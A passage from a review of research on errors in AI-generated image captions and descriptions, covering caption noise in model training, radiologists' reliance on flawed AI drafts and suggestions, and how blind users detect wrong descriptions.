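*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft from ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University, tests how hallucinations in captions affect image generators. The researchers recaptioned 400,000 web pictures with two VLMs, LLaVA-1.6 and Share-Captioner. Share-Captioner, which HalDec-Bench lists as ShareGPT, had the highest error rate in that benchmark. GPT-4o checked whether each object mentioned in 1,000 of the captions was visible. The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of captions, and GPT-4o judged the pictures it generated from 800 prompts about positions, colours, counts and features such as open eyes.

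| Training text | Words | Objects mentioned | Objects not in the picture | Generated pictures that matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The original web texts were short but no more accurate. By these figures, a Share-Captioner caption mentioned about 1.3 invented objects and 5.2 real ones, compared with 0.4 and 1.7 for a web text. The captions had about three times as many errors but also three times as much correct information, and the generator trained on them did better.

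The captions with the highest hallucination rate also led to the best generator, but this doesn't show that hallucinations help. The two VLMs' captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and a gap of 2.7 points on 800 prompts could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't answer the question in its title, although its abstract claims that even subtle differences in accuracy have significant effects.

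Yu and colleagues also tried giving less weight to words that a VLM's probabilities marked as suspect. The share of matching pictures rose by 1.5 points with either model's captions, but accuracy on counts fell from 21% to 12% with LLaVA's.

All of these results should be treated with caution because the paper is unfinished. It has placeholders for a dataset's size and a model's name, and it defines its object count in two different ways. One table is supposed to cover only LLaVA's captions but repeats the main result for Share-Captioner's.

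### VLMs that learn from flawed captions

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, tested whether a captioning model picks up the errors in its training captions. They trained four copies of the captioning model BLIP, one on short human-written captions for MSCOCO pictures and the others on three sets of longer captions produced with the help of AI models. Each copy then described new pictures. The error rates below come from CHAIR, the word-matching measure of invented objects. Coverage is the share of the objects in a picture that the caption mentions.

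| Training captions | Training captions with an invented object | The trained model's captions with one | Coverage in training | Coverage by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0% | 4.7% | 42.6% | 45.7% |
| CapsFusion | 3.5% | 7.2% | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| FuseCap | 9.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| ShareGPT4V | 20.7% | 21.5% | 61.7% | 56.3% |

The models' error rates closely followed those of their training captions. Hirota and colleagues conclude that training also amplifies the errors, since every model produced a higher share of captions with invented objects than its training set contained. But the largest increase, 4.7 points, was in the model trained on human-written captions, whose own error rate is automatically zero because CHAIR treats anything they mention as present. Some of the increase is therefore probably due to mistakes BLIP would have made whatever captions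 it was trained on.

Caption length accounts for part of the gap between the models. The model trained on ShareGPT4V wrote captions about 14 times as long as those from the model trained on human captions. It invented 6.9% of the objects it mentioned, compared with 3.1% for the other model, a much smaller difference than in the table.

The study also found that omissions differed between pictures of men and pictures of women. ShareGPT4V's captions were much more likely to mention a handbag when the picture showed a man than when it showed a woman, while human captions mentioned handbags about equally often for both. Averaged over all types of object, the rate at which captions mentioned an object that was present differed between men and women by 24.9 points in ShareGPT4V's captions and 30.5 points in those of the model trained on them. The gap was 7.0 points in human captions and 7.8 points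 in those of the model trained on human captions. Checking each statement against the picture would not reveal this difference, because a caption that leaves out a woman's handbag can be entirely true.

Enriched captions differ from human ones in many ways, so a more controlled test is to add errors to some of the captions in one set. For *The Effect of Data Corruption on Multimodal Long Form Responses*, Kaplan, Roger and colleagues (2024) masked each word of a long caption with a probability of one half, then had Google's Gemini fill the gaps without access to the picture. In one caption, a woman working on a laptop in a wheat field became a woman reading a book, and her black headband became white.

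The replacement words, like many natural hallucinations, are words that are likely in the text, but these captions are more heavily damaged than most generated captions. The researchers first trained a VLM on 1.23 million undamaged examples, mostly questions and short captions, and then on long captions, some of them corrupted. Corrupting a small part of the long captions made the model's long descriptions significantly worse but had little effect on its short answers or its answers to multiple-choice questions.

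The order of training may explain some of that difference, because the model had learned to answer short questions from clean data before it trained on corrupted data, which contained only long captions. Corrupted questions and answers might well have damaged its short answers instead. Still, a developer who tested the model only with short questions would have missed the damage from the corrupted captions.

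### Longer captions and the prompts people write

More recent experiments mostly compare captions of different lengths or from different models, without separating precision from recall. For *Lens*, the Microsoft team used GPT-4.1 to write brief and detailed captions for the same 130 million pictures. They trained three small generators, one on the brief captions, one on the detailed captions and one on an even mix. The generator trained only on detailed captions did best, which fits the bottom rows of Cheng and colleagues' table. GPT-4.1 presumably made more mistakes in the detailed captions, but the benefit of the extra content outweighed them.

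In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a drawback when they trained generators on different mixtures of short and long captions and tested them with GenEval, whose prompts are short.

| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Same prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts expanded to a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

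The generator trained only on long captions did worst with short prompts and best when a language model had expanded them. Repeating a prompt, which adds no information, raised this generator's score from 0.17 to 0.49, so the problem was partly the unfamiliar length. Accurate and complete captions can therefore still prepare a generator poorly for the prompts people write.

Zeng and colleagues also compared captions from five Qwen VLMs and found that the choice of VLM substantially affected the trained generator. They used the largest of the five for their final model. Their experiment doesn't show whether that VLM's captions helped because they were more accurate, more detailed or just phrased differently.

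### Filtering the captions

Developers can also discard bad captions before training. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) used a CLIP-based score to decide whether to keep or replace a picture's web text. This should catch an advertisement for bedroom furniture under a photograph of a motorcycle, but is less likely to catch a wrong colour. In HalDec-Bench, TripletCLIP, a variant of CLIP designed to detect such details, did barely better than guessing.

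Strong VLMs make better filters. Saito and colleagues had Llama-4 score the sentences in HalDec-Bench and kept the top 20%. This reduced the share of wrong sentences in GPT-4o's captions from 8.2% to 5.0%. Out of every 1,000 of those sentences, the filter discarded 72 wrong ones and 728 correct ones.

Saito and colleagues also tested whether filtering captions improves a model trained on them. Qwen-2 generated 5 million captions, and Qwen3-VL scored them. The researchers trained one copy of CLIP on about a million high-scoring captions and another on a random selection, then measured how often each copy's top five search results included the right one.

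| Training captions | MSCOCO, finding the picture | MSCOCO, finding the text | Flickr8k, finding the picture | Flickr8k, finding the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.5% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| Random selection | 56.3% | 75.8% | 81.7% | 93.6% |
| Filtered selection | 58.6% | 77.1% | 84.1% | 93.0% |

Filtering improved scores on three of the four measures by 1.3 to 2.4 points. The most likely reason is that the filtered captions had fewer errors, but the filter may also have favoured certain kinds of pictures or captions.

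Discarding four out of five captions may do less harm than it seems. When Zeng and colleagues cut a training set from 13.7 million pictures to 0.4 million and repeated the remaining pictures more often, their generator became only slightly worse. Deleting single sentences is riskier, because the picture stays in the training set with less of its content labelled. Detectors also tend to give general sentences higher scores, so a sentence filter could remove the details that made generated captions useful.

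Filters work worst on mistakes that the captioning and checking models share. For example, VLMs often give the usual number of legs or ears for an animal that has an unusual number. If they do this when writing training captions, nearly all the unusual cases will be mislabeled, and a checker with the same bias will fail to remove them. A generator trained on those captions would have few correctly labeled examples of a four-eared rabbit to learn from, even if the collection contained many pictures of one.

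## Studies of doctors who receive wrong AI output

A radiologist who receives a drafted report can also see the scan, and so can catch mistakes in the draft before they reach the patient's record. Studies of how well radiologists do this use two kinds of AI output: draft reports, which are free text that the radiologist edits and signs, and suggestions, such as a mark on the image or a category for how suspicious the image looks.

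Researchers have studied suggestions more closely than drafts, partly because it is easy to tell whether a reader followed a suggestion. These studies are only indirect evidence about drafts. A radiologist who gets a suggestion still has to write the report, whereas a false sentence in a draft stays in the report unless somebody removes it, which could make errors in drafts more likely to get through. But editing a draft means reading it sentence by sentence, and that may prompt more checking than a suggestion does.

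### Drafts with planted errors

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot study with planted errors. One board-certified radiologist and two residents (doctors still training in radiology) each reported on 20 chest CT scans. They edited a draft for half of the scans and, as is usual practice, a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. The researchers matched the two halves for age, sex and complexity, and rotated the doctors so that each scan had reports of both kinds.

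GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting findings from the scans' original reports into the template. For half of the scans, it also introduced one to three deliberate errors, such as inventing a finding or leaving one out. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not the finding was correct. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

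| | Standard template | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reports (one lost to a recording error) | 29 | 30 |
| Median time per report | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in total errors (11 with the template and 8 with the drafts) was not. Time savings varied between readers, and one reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds with drafts, although that reader's median fell slightly.

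Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts can save time without a loss of accuracy, even when some contain errors. But the pilot can't show that the planted errors were harmless. Only about 15 of the signed reports started from a flawed draft, and the published results don't show how many of the eight errors were in those reports. If six were, the rate would be 0.40 per report with flawed drafts and 0.13 with clean ones. The average would still be 0.27, but a flawed draft would be slightly worse than no draft. The researchers compared each group with the template and found no significant difference, but with so few reports they could have detected only a very large effect. They also didn't report how many of the planted errors the readers removed.

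The drafts were probably also better than real VLM drafts. GPT-4 copied the findings from a radiologist's report, so whatever it didn't deliberately change was likely to be right, including subtle findings that a VLM might have missed on the scan. The highlighting drew attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones, because where a finding was omitted, the draft had only the template's usual sentence about a normal chest. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software, and one of the four co-founded it.

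Some of the same researchers later tested the company's own system, which drafts reports from scans. In *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists each reported on 50 scans, switching between using drafts and ordinary reporting every five scans. The researchers compared each report with the consensus of the other six readers. When the consensus was that an acute condition was present, readers using a draft agreed 86% of the time, compared with 63% for readers without one. When the consensus was that it was absent, the figures were 98% and 97%. Readers were also more confident with the drafts and found the work less demanding.

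However, about half of the readers who formed each consensus had presumably received the same draft. If most of them left an invented finding in place, the consensus would include it, and the readers who kept it would count as correct. Better agreement could therefore come from accurate drafts or from several readers keeping the same mistake.

### Drafts in hospital use

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, introduced AI-written drafts for X-ray reports in late 2023. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with the drafts and 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the drafts. The mean reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts got no faster over the same period,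 so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop.

Other radiologists then reviewed 400 reports of each kind without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. There were 16 addenda, which are corrections to a signed report, before and 17 after.

The radiologists' edits amounted to 31 words for every 100 in the draft for a typical chest X-ray, and 63 for other parts of the body. This measure combines corrected mistakes with changes of phrasing, so it doesn't show how many errors they removed. The study also wasn't randomised. The radiologists chose whether to open the template with the draft, so they may have used it more where it worked well. Addenda are a weak check on omissions, because an omission leads to an addendum only if someone notices it.

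In one part of the study, individual drafts can be compared with signed reports. Software searched the drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, without alerting doctors. Among 97,651 X-rays, radiologists recorded 33 such cases in the signed reports. The software missed nine of them because the AI had written in the drafts that there was no significant collapse. Eight of the nine were small or uncertain.

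Those nine cases are less reassuring than they seem. Only some of Northwestern's radiologists had access to the drafts, so the people who reported the nine may never have received the wrong text. The study also treated the signed reports as correct, so if a radiologist had accepted a draft that omitted a collapse, the patient would have counted as not having one.

The group's later study of CT reports had similar results. AI drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, with no difference in the rate of addenda (Carey, 2025, *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*).

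*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a stronger design, because it compared reports written with and without an AI draft for the same patients. For each of 296 patients in three Chinese hospitals, one junior radiologist wrote a report with a draft and another wrote one without. A senior radiologist revised the reports before anyone used them for treatment. The junior radiologists' reports had an average quality rating of 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without, and took an average of 120.6 seconds instead of 147.6. The ratings also varied less with drafts, which suggests fewer very poor reports.

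This design would let researchers pick out the patients whose draft was wrong and compare each patient's two reports. But Bai and colleagues' main results are averages over all the patients, and none of these hospital studies reports how many errors in its drafts reached a signed report.

### How closely radiologists follow drafts

Smaller studies give some idea of how much a draft influences its reader. Hong and colleagues had five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead, the model that outperformed radiologists in Lim and colleagues' comparison. The average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds with the drafts, according to *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

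The readers' performance also became more alike when they used the drafts. Their sensitivity (recall) ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them. Their specificity, the share of normal cases correctly reported as normal, ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them. The drafts therefore helped the reader who had missed the most findings, but the reader with the highest specificity must have dropped by at least six percentage points. These may have been the same person, since a radiologist who reports few findings tends to miss more real ones but report fewer false ones.

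When the five radiologists read one of the X-rays without AI, three of them noted a nodule. The AI draft mentioned scattered calcifications, which are often harmless traces of an old infection. With the draft, four radiologists reported the calcifications and only one still reported the nodule. The article doesn't establish whether the nodule was real, so the draft may have led radiologists to drop either a mistaken finding or a true one.

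Readers may also check less as they get used to a system. In another study by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from a different model. The share of drafts they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, while reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* (2025). The drafts presumably didn't improve during the study, so the radiologists may have stopped making unnecessary changes or become less careful. The researchers caution that the higher approval rate did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

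Radiologists may not have much time to check AI drafts. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), drafts reduced the median time for a chest X-ray report from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays in the normal category. A radiologist can recognise a clearly normal chest quickly, but 12 seconds leaves little time to look for anything the draft left out.

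*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes automatic checks on 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, none of which involved images. The checks found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Obvious faults such as the wrong patient's name were rarer in the drafts they used, but failures to refer a patient for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, so that difference amounts to one or two messages, though it fits the expectation that people notice a wrong name more easily than missing advice.

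### Wrong categories and false marks

Experiments in which doctors receive suggestions measure the effect of a wrong output more directly. In the best known, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides next steps such as a biopsy. They received a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40 (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

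| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the baseline is mammograms read with right suggestions rather than mammograms read without AI. Right suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so part of each drop is the loss of that help. The 30% error rate was also far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But even very experienced radiologists, with the mammogram in front of them, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

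Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used real software and a fairer comparison. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm.

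The three least experienced readers, all residents, were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software and 9 times without it. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

The radiologists sometimes changed a decision without changing their minds. Two of them said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A false finding in a draft might have a similar effect if the hospital kept the draft on file.

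In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. They gave 20 residents written descriptions of invented breast cases, along with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. A wrong estimate lowered the share of correct treatment decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among advanced ones. The residents had no images to check, but the written descriptions were accurate, and the early-stage residents followed the wrong estimate instead. They may have been unable to interpret the descriptions well enough to reject the estimate.

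Training in AI seems to help less than training in radiology. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

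### Cancers that the software missed

An omission in a draft is more like a missing mark on an image than a wrong mark. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested missing marks with ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme. The readers looked at 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with marks from commercial software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 normal mammograms that it falsely marked.

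AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it when the software missed a cancer. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on mammograms where the software marked something harmless, so the false marks did not worsen the readers' performance. This suggests that omissions may be the greater danger, and the researchers recommend that developers focus on reducing missed cancers.

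The drop may partly reflect the order of the readings, because every reader worked without AI first. If readers had become more reluctant to call women back by the second session, they would have found fewer of the cancers the AI missed and raised fewer false alarms on normal mammograms, and both happened. Eye-tracking gives some evidence that the missing marks made a difference, since readers fixed their eyes on the missed-cancer cases slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), but that change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity.

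Many readers in Kim and colleagues' study were similarly unworried about what the aneurysm software might have overlooked, and assumed that its developers had tuned it to miss very little. A radiologist with the same confidence in a drafting system would have little reason to search for findings that the draft didn't mention. That confidence would be misplaced with the report-writing models in Lim and colleagues' study, several of which missed at least half of the cases of fluid around the lungs.

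### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Doctors might follow wrong advice because they can't tell why the system gave it, so an explanation might help. Pesapane and colleagues tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, after shifting 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* (2026) reports that radiologists followed a wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before making a decision. With a heatmap that showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the rate fell to 32 of 180 (17.8%).

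Showing the AI's suggestion only after the radiologists had read the mammogram helped surprisingly little. They still changed a correct first impression to match a wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The heatmap sessions seem to have come last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

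Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with advice and written explanations from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026), better explanations made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion but also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. Greater expertise roughly halved those odds.

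In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a chest wall tumour as a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and supported this with a detailed description of how the mass looked on CT. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. Written explanations and heatmaps had different effects, perhaps because a heatmap directs the reader back to the image, whereas good prose can make looking again seem unnecessary.

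Of the suggestion experiments, this one is the most similar to giving doctors draft reports, because a draft is also fluent medical prose. Lingshu's reports are clearly worded but often faulty, so fluency is a poor sign of accuracy.

### How a good average can hide harm

The hospital studies found that quality held steady or improved, while the experiments found that it fell sharply when the AI was wrong. Both findings can be true because the hospital averages mostly come from cases where the AI was right.

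Suppose radiologists report on 1,000 scans, and the AI's draft is correct for 900 and wrong for 100. The wrong drafts tend to be for harder scans, so the radiologists would do worse on those even without a draft. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Draft | Scans | Correct reports without drafts | Correct reports with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 765 (85%) | 828 (92%) |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) | 35 (35%) |
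| All | 1,000 | 825 (82.5%) | 863 (86.3%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.8 points, although accuracy on scans with a wrong draft falls by 25. If $w$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $g$ the gain in accuracy from a correct draft and $h$ the loss from a wrong one, the overall change is

$$(1-w)g-wh=0.9\times0.07-0.1\times0.25=0.038$$

The average improves as long as $w$, the share of suggestions that are wrong, is below $g/(g+h)$, where $g$ is the gain from a correct suggestion and $h$ is the loss from a wrong one. Here that threshold is about 22%. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so the same gains and losses would have lowered the average.

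With these numbers, a hospital should still use the drafts, because 38 more patients in every 1,000 get a correct report. But the patients who benefit are mostly different from those who are worse off, and some errors may be more serious than others. If the extra correct reports mainly concern minor findings and the wrong drafts omit cancers, patient outcomes could get worse even though more reports are correct.

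If a correct draft raises accuracy by only 2.8 points, the gains and losses almost cancel out. A review of 400 drafted reports, like the one at Northwestern, would include about 40 that started from a wrong draft. Ten of those would be wrong because of the draft, and about ten of the reports that started from a correct draft would be right because of it. The reviewers would find no difference in overall quality, just as they would if the drafts had no effect on accuracy.

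In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, sensitivity across all nine readers rose from 88% to 97% with the software, and specificity stayed at 79%. Among the residents, sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, but specificity fell from 81% to 66%. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but it fits their greater suspicion of the spots the software falsely marked.

Large trials are the best evidence on whether AI does more good than harm overall. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported mammogram screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Cancers discovered between screenings, some of which the earlier screening may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). Radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers because the software did, but the total number of missed cancers apparently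 didn't rise. The software helped radiologists read mammograms and did not draft reports, so the result may not apply to AI-drafted reports.

To estimate $h$ for drafts, researchers would need three reports on each scan: the draft, the signed report, and one by a radiologist who never received the draft. They would also need a more reliable source, such as a CT scan when the original is an X-ray, to establish which findings were real. If the draft and the signed report both omit a collapsed lung, the independent report helps to show whether the draft caused the radiologist's omission or whether radiologists tend to miss it anyway.

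## Studies of blind people who use AI image descriptions

A radiologist who doubts a draft report can look at the scan, but a blind person who doubts a description usually can't look at the photograph. They notice an error only if it clashes with something else they know, such as how the object feels, where they are or the content of a second description. Omissions rarely clash with anything. (Some people in these studies have low vision and can make out part of a picture, so not everyone is equally dependent on the text.)

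### Wrong captions that people explained away

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) examined how blind people reacted to Microsoft's captioning software. The software was much less accurate than current VLMs, so its error rate is out of date, but people's reactions to its errors are still relevant.

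The researchers first interviewed six people as they went through 14 tweets with captioned pictures. Four of the participants had been blind since birth, and two had minimal light perception. Four captions were completely wrong, and another four left out something important. The researchers warned the participants that captions could be wrong, and the least certain captions began with a disclaimer.

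In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by supposing that the skateboarder was an old man. She had said she never retweeted a photo without asking her daughter about it, but she would probably have retweeted this one. She expected that her friends would have objected to the political post. Another tweet, about Italy's treatment of gay people, had a picture of two statues and a caption about a person with a tennis racquet. A participant guessed that the tennis player might be gay.

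These people noticed that the caption didn't fit the tweet, but they invented a connection between the two instead of concluding that the caption was wrong. People can therefore miss an error even when they notice that a caption conflicts with its context.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. They showed ten tweets to 100 visually impaired Twitter users. Some got captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others got captions that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Two further groups got these captions with words instead of percentages, which made no significant difference.

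When a caption clashed with its tweet, people trusted it less if its wording stressed the possibility of error (1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0). They also found it less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8). When a caption fitted its tweet, the same wording made it seem slightly more helpful (4.0, compared with 3.8). Overall, wording had no significant effect on trust in the captions.

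MacLeod and colleagues recommend wording that stresses the chance of error. The effect they found is in the direction that supports this, but it is small. Their statistical test also appears to treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

A caption can fit its tweet and still be wrong. For example, a picture of two otters in a tweet about wildlife photography had a caption about a swimming bear. Wording that makes fitting captions seem more helpful could increase reliance on such errors. The confidence estimates were also unreliable. The software assigned 98% confidence to a caption that identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse, so the verbal version meant to encourage doubt began "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

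### How people check and contest descriptions

In *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, described how they dealt with errors in apps they used every day or every week. All used Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for reading text and describing scenes. Seven also used Be My AI, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and lets people ask follow-up questions.

Many participants had learned an app's weaknesses by trying it where they already knew the answer. One person used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed tequila brands that the bar didn't sell. People also easily corrected routine misreadings, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" in a web address. They tended to avoid questions whose answers they couldn't easily check, such as whether clothes had stains.

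People used touch and sound to check descriptions of objects they were holding. When an app identified a packet as possibly ice pops, its owner could feel that it was corn on the cob. Seeing AI described another person's shirt as light blue, but the person knew from the fabric that it was the lavender one. For important matters, people often asked someone sighted. This can also confirm a description that seems wrong. One teacher doubted that there was a vending machine in the staff room until a colleague confirmed it.

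Some participants compared descriptions from several apps, but this can reveal an error without showing what is correct. When one app described a clock and another a hat, the user still didn't know what was in the room. Another participant used Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, to give to family for emergencies. They checked the number by dialling it and reached the school counsellor instead.

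That person then told Be My AI about the mistake, got an apology, and believed that such feedback would improve the system. Be My AI described another participant's white cane as a hiking pole, and kept that description even after the participant asked whether the object might be a white cane.

The participants disagreed about confidence ratings. One thought that a low rating on a scanned document would save time by showing when to find a human reader. Another objected that the app has no correct copy of the document to compare its output with, and a third did not care why an app had failed.

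People who check carefully may still blame the wrong cause for an error. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant would always double-check information about medicine, but participants often blamed everyday errors on their own camera angle or lighting. They must sometimes be right, because blurred and badly framed photos do cause errors. But a person who blames the photo will probably take another one and trust the next answer.

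### High trust and frequent wrong answers

Interviews can't show how often errors get past people, because nobody can report an error they didn't notice. A diary study can measure this better if researchers keep the photographs and check the AI's answers against them.

*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported early results from a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app that the researchers had built on GPT-4o. In 60 entries from six of the participants, trust averaged 3.75 out of 5 and satisfaction 4.15. Some people used the app to identify medicines and get advice about doses. The early results didn't include a count of wrong answers.

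In the full analysis, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined all 551 entries, dated October to December 2024. The average ratings hardly changed, at 3.76 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. The app first described each photo in one sentence, and 91.8% of these descriptions contained no hallucination. People could then ask questions. The researchers judged 549 of these questions answerable from the photo.

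| Result | All answerable questions (549) | Questions about text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or partly correct with nothing false | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
| Contained something false | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| Refused | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |

About 46% of the answers about text, excluding refusals and failures, contained something false. Nothing in the answers indicated these errors, which included wrong cooking times, wrong addresses and a medicine dose of 100 mg confused with 200 mg.

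Harder questions explain the drop in accuracy after the first description better than conversation length does. A one-sentence description can stick to the main subject, but answering a question about cooking time requires reading the small print. The researchers relate the drop to earlier findings that models become less reliable in longer conversations, but length is unlikely to be the main reason here, since people asked fewer than two questions per conversation on average.

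People gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries with a completed survey. This number can't be compared directly with the 122 false answers, because one conversation could contain several false answers and each rating covered the whole entry, including a first description that was usually right. But low ratings typically came from people who discovered an error straight away, either by acting on the answer or by asking someone sighted, so many of the other false answers probably went unnoticed.

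The same research group had run a similar study with an older captioning model. Participants' trust in that model averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with about 3.07 for the GPT-4o app after conversion to that scale. The older model's descriptions were also much less accurate, so people's trust does depend on quality, though it may depend mostly on the errors they can detect. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers, which would make later errors harder to catch.

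GPT-4o is now an old model, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But if the remaining errors are rarer and subtler, people will have fewer chances to learn when to be suspicious of a description.

### Several descriptions instead of one

Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed compared apps by hand. Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a tool that does this for the user, described in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). It collects three descriptions from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model then breaks the nine descriptions into single facts, groups those about the same thing and writes a summary of where the descriptions agree, where they differ and what only some of them mention.

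Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, tested the tool on nine difficult images, including blurred photos, a map and a chart. Each person got a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the summary with a merged description for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

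| | One description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

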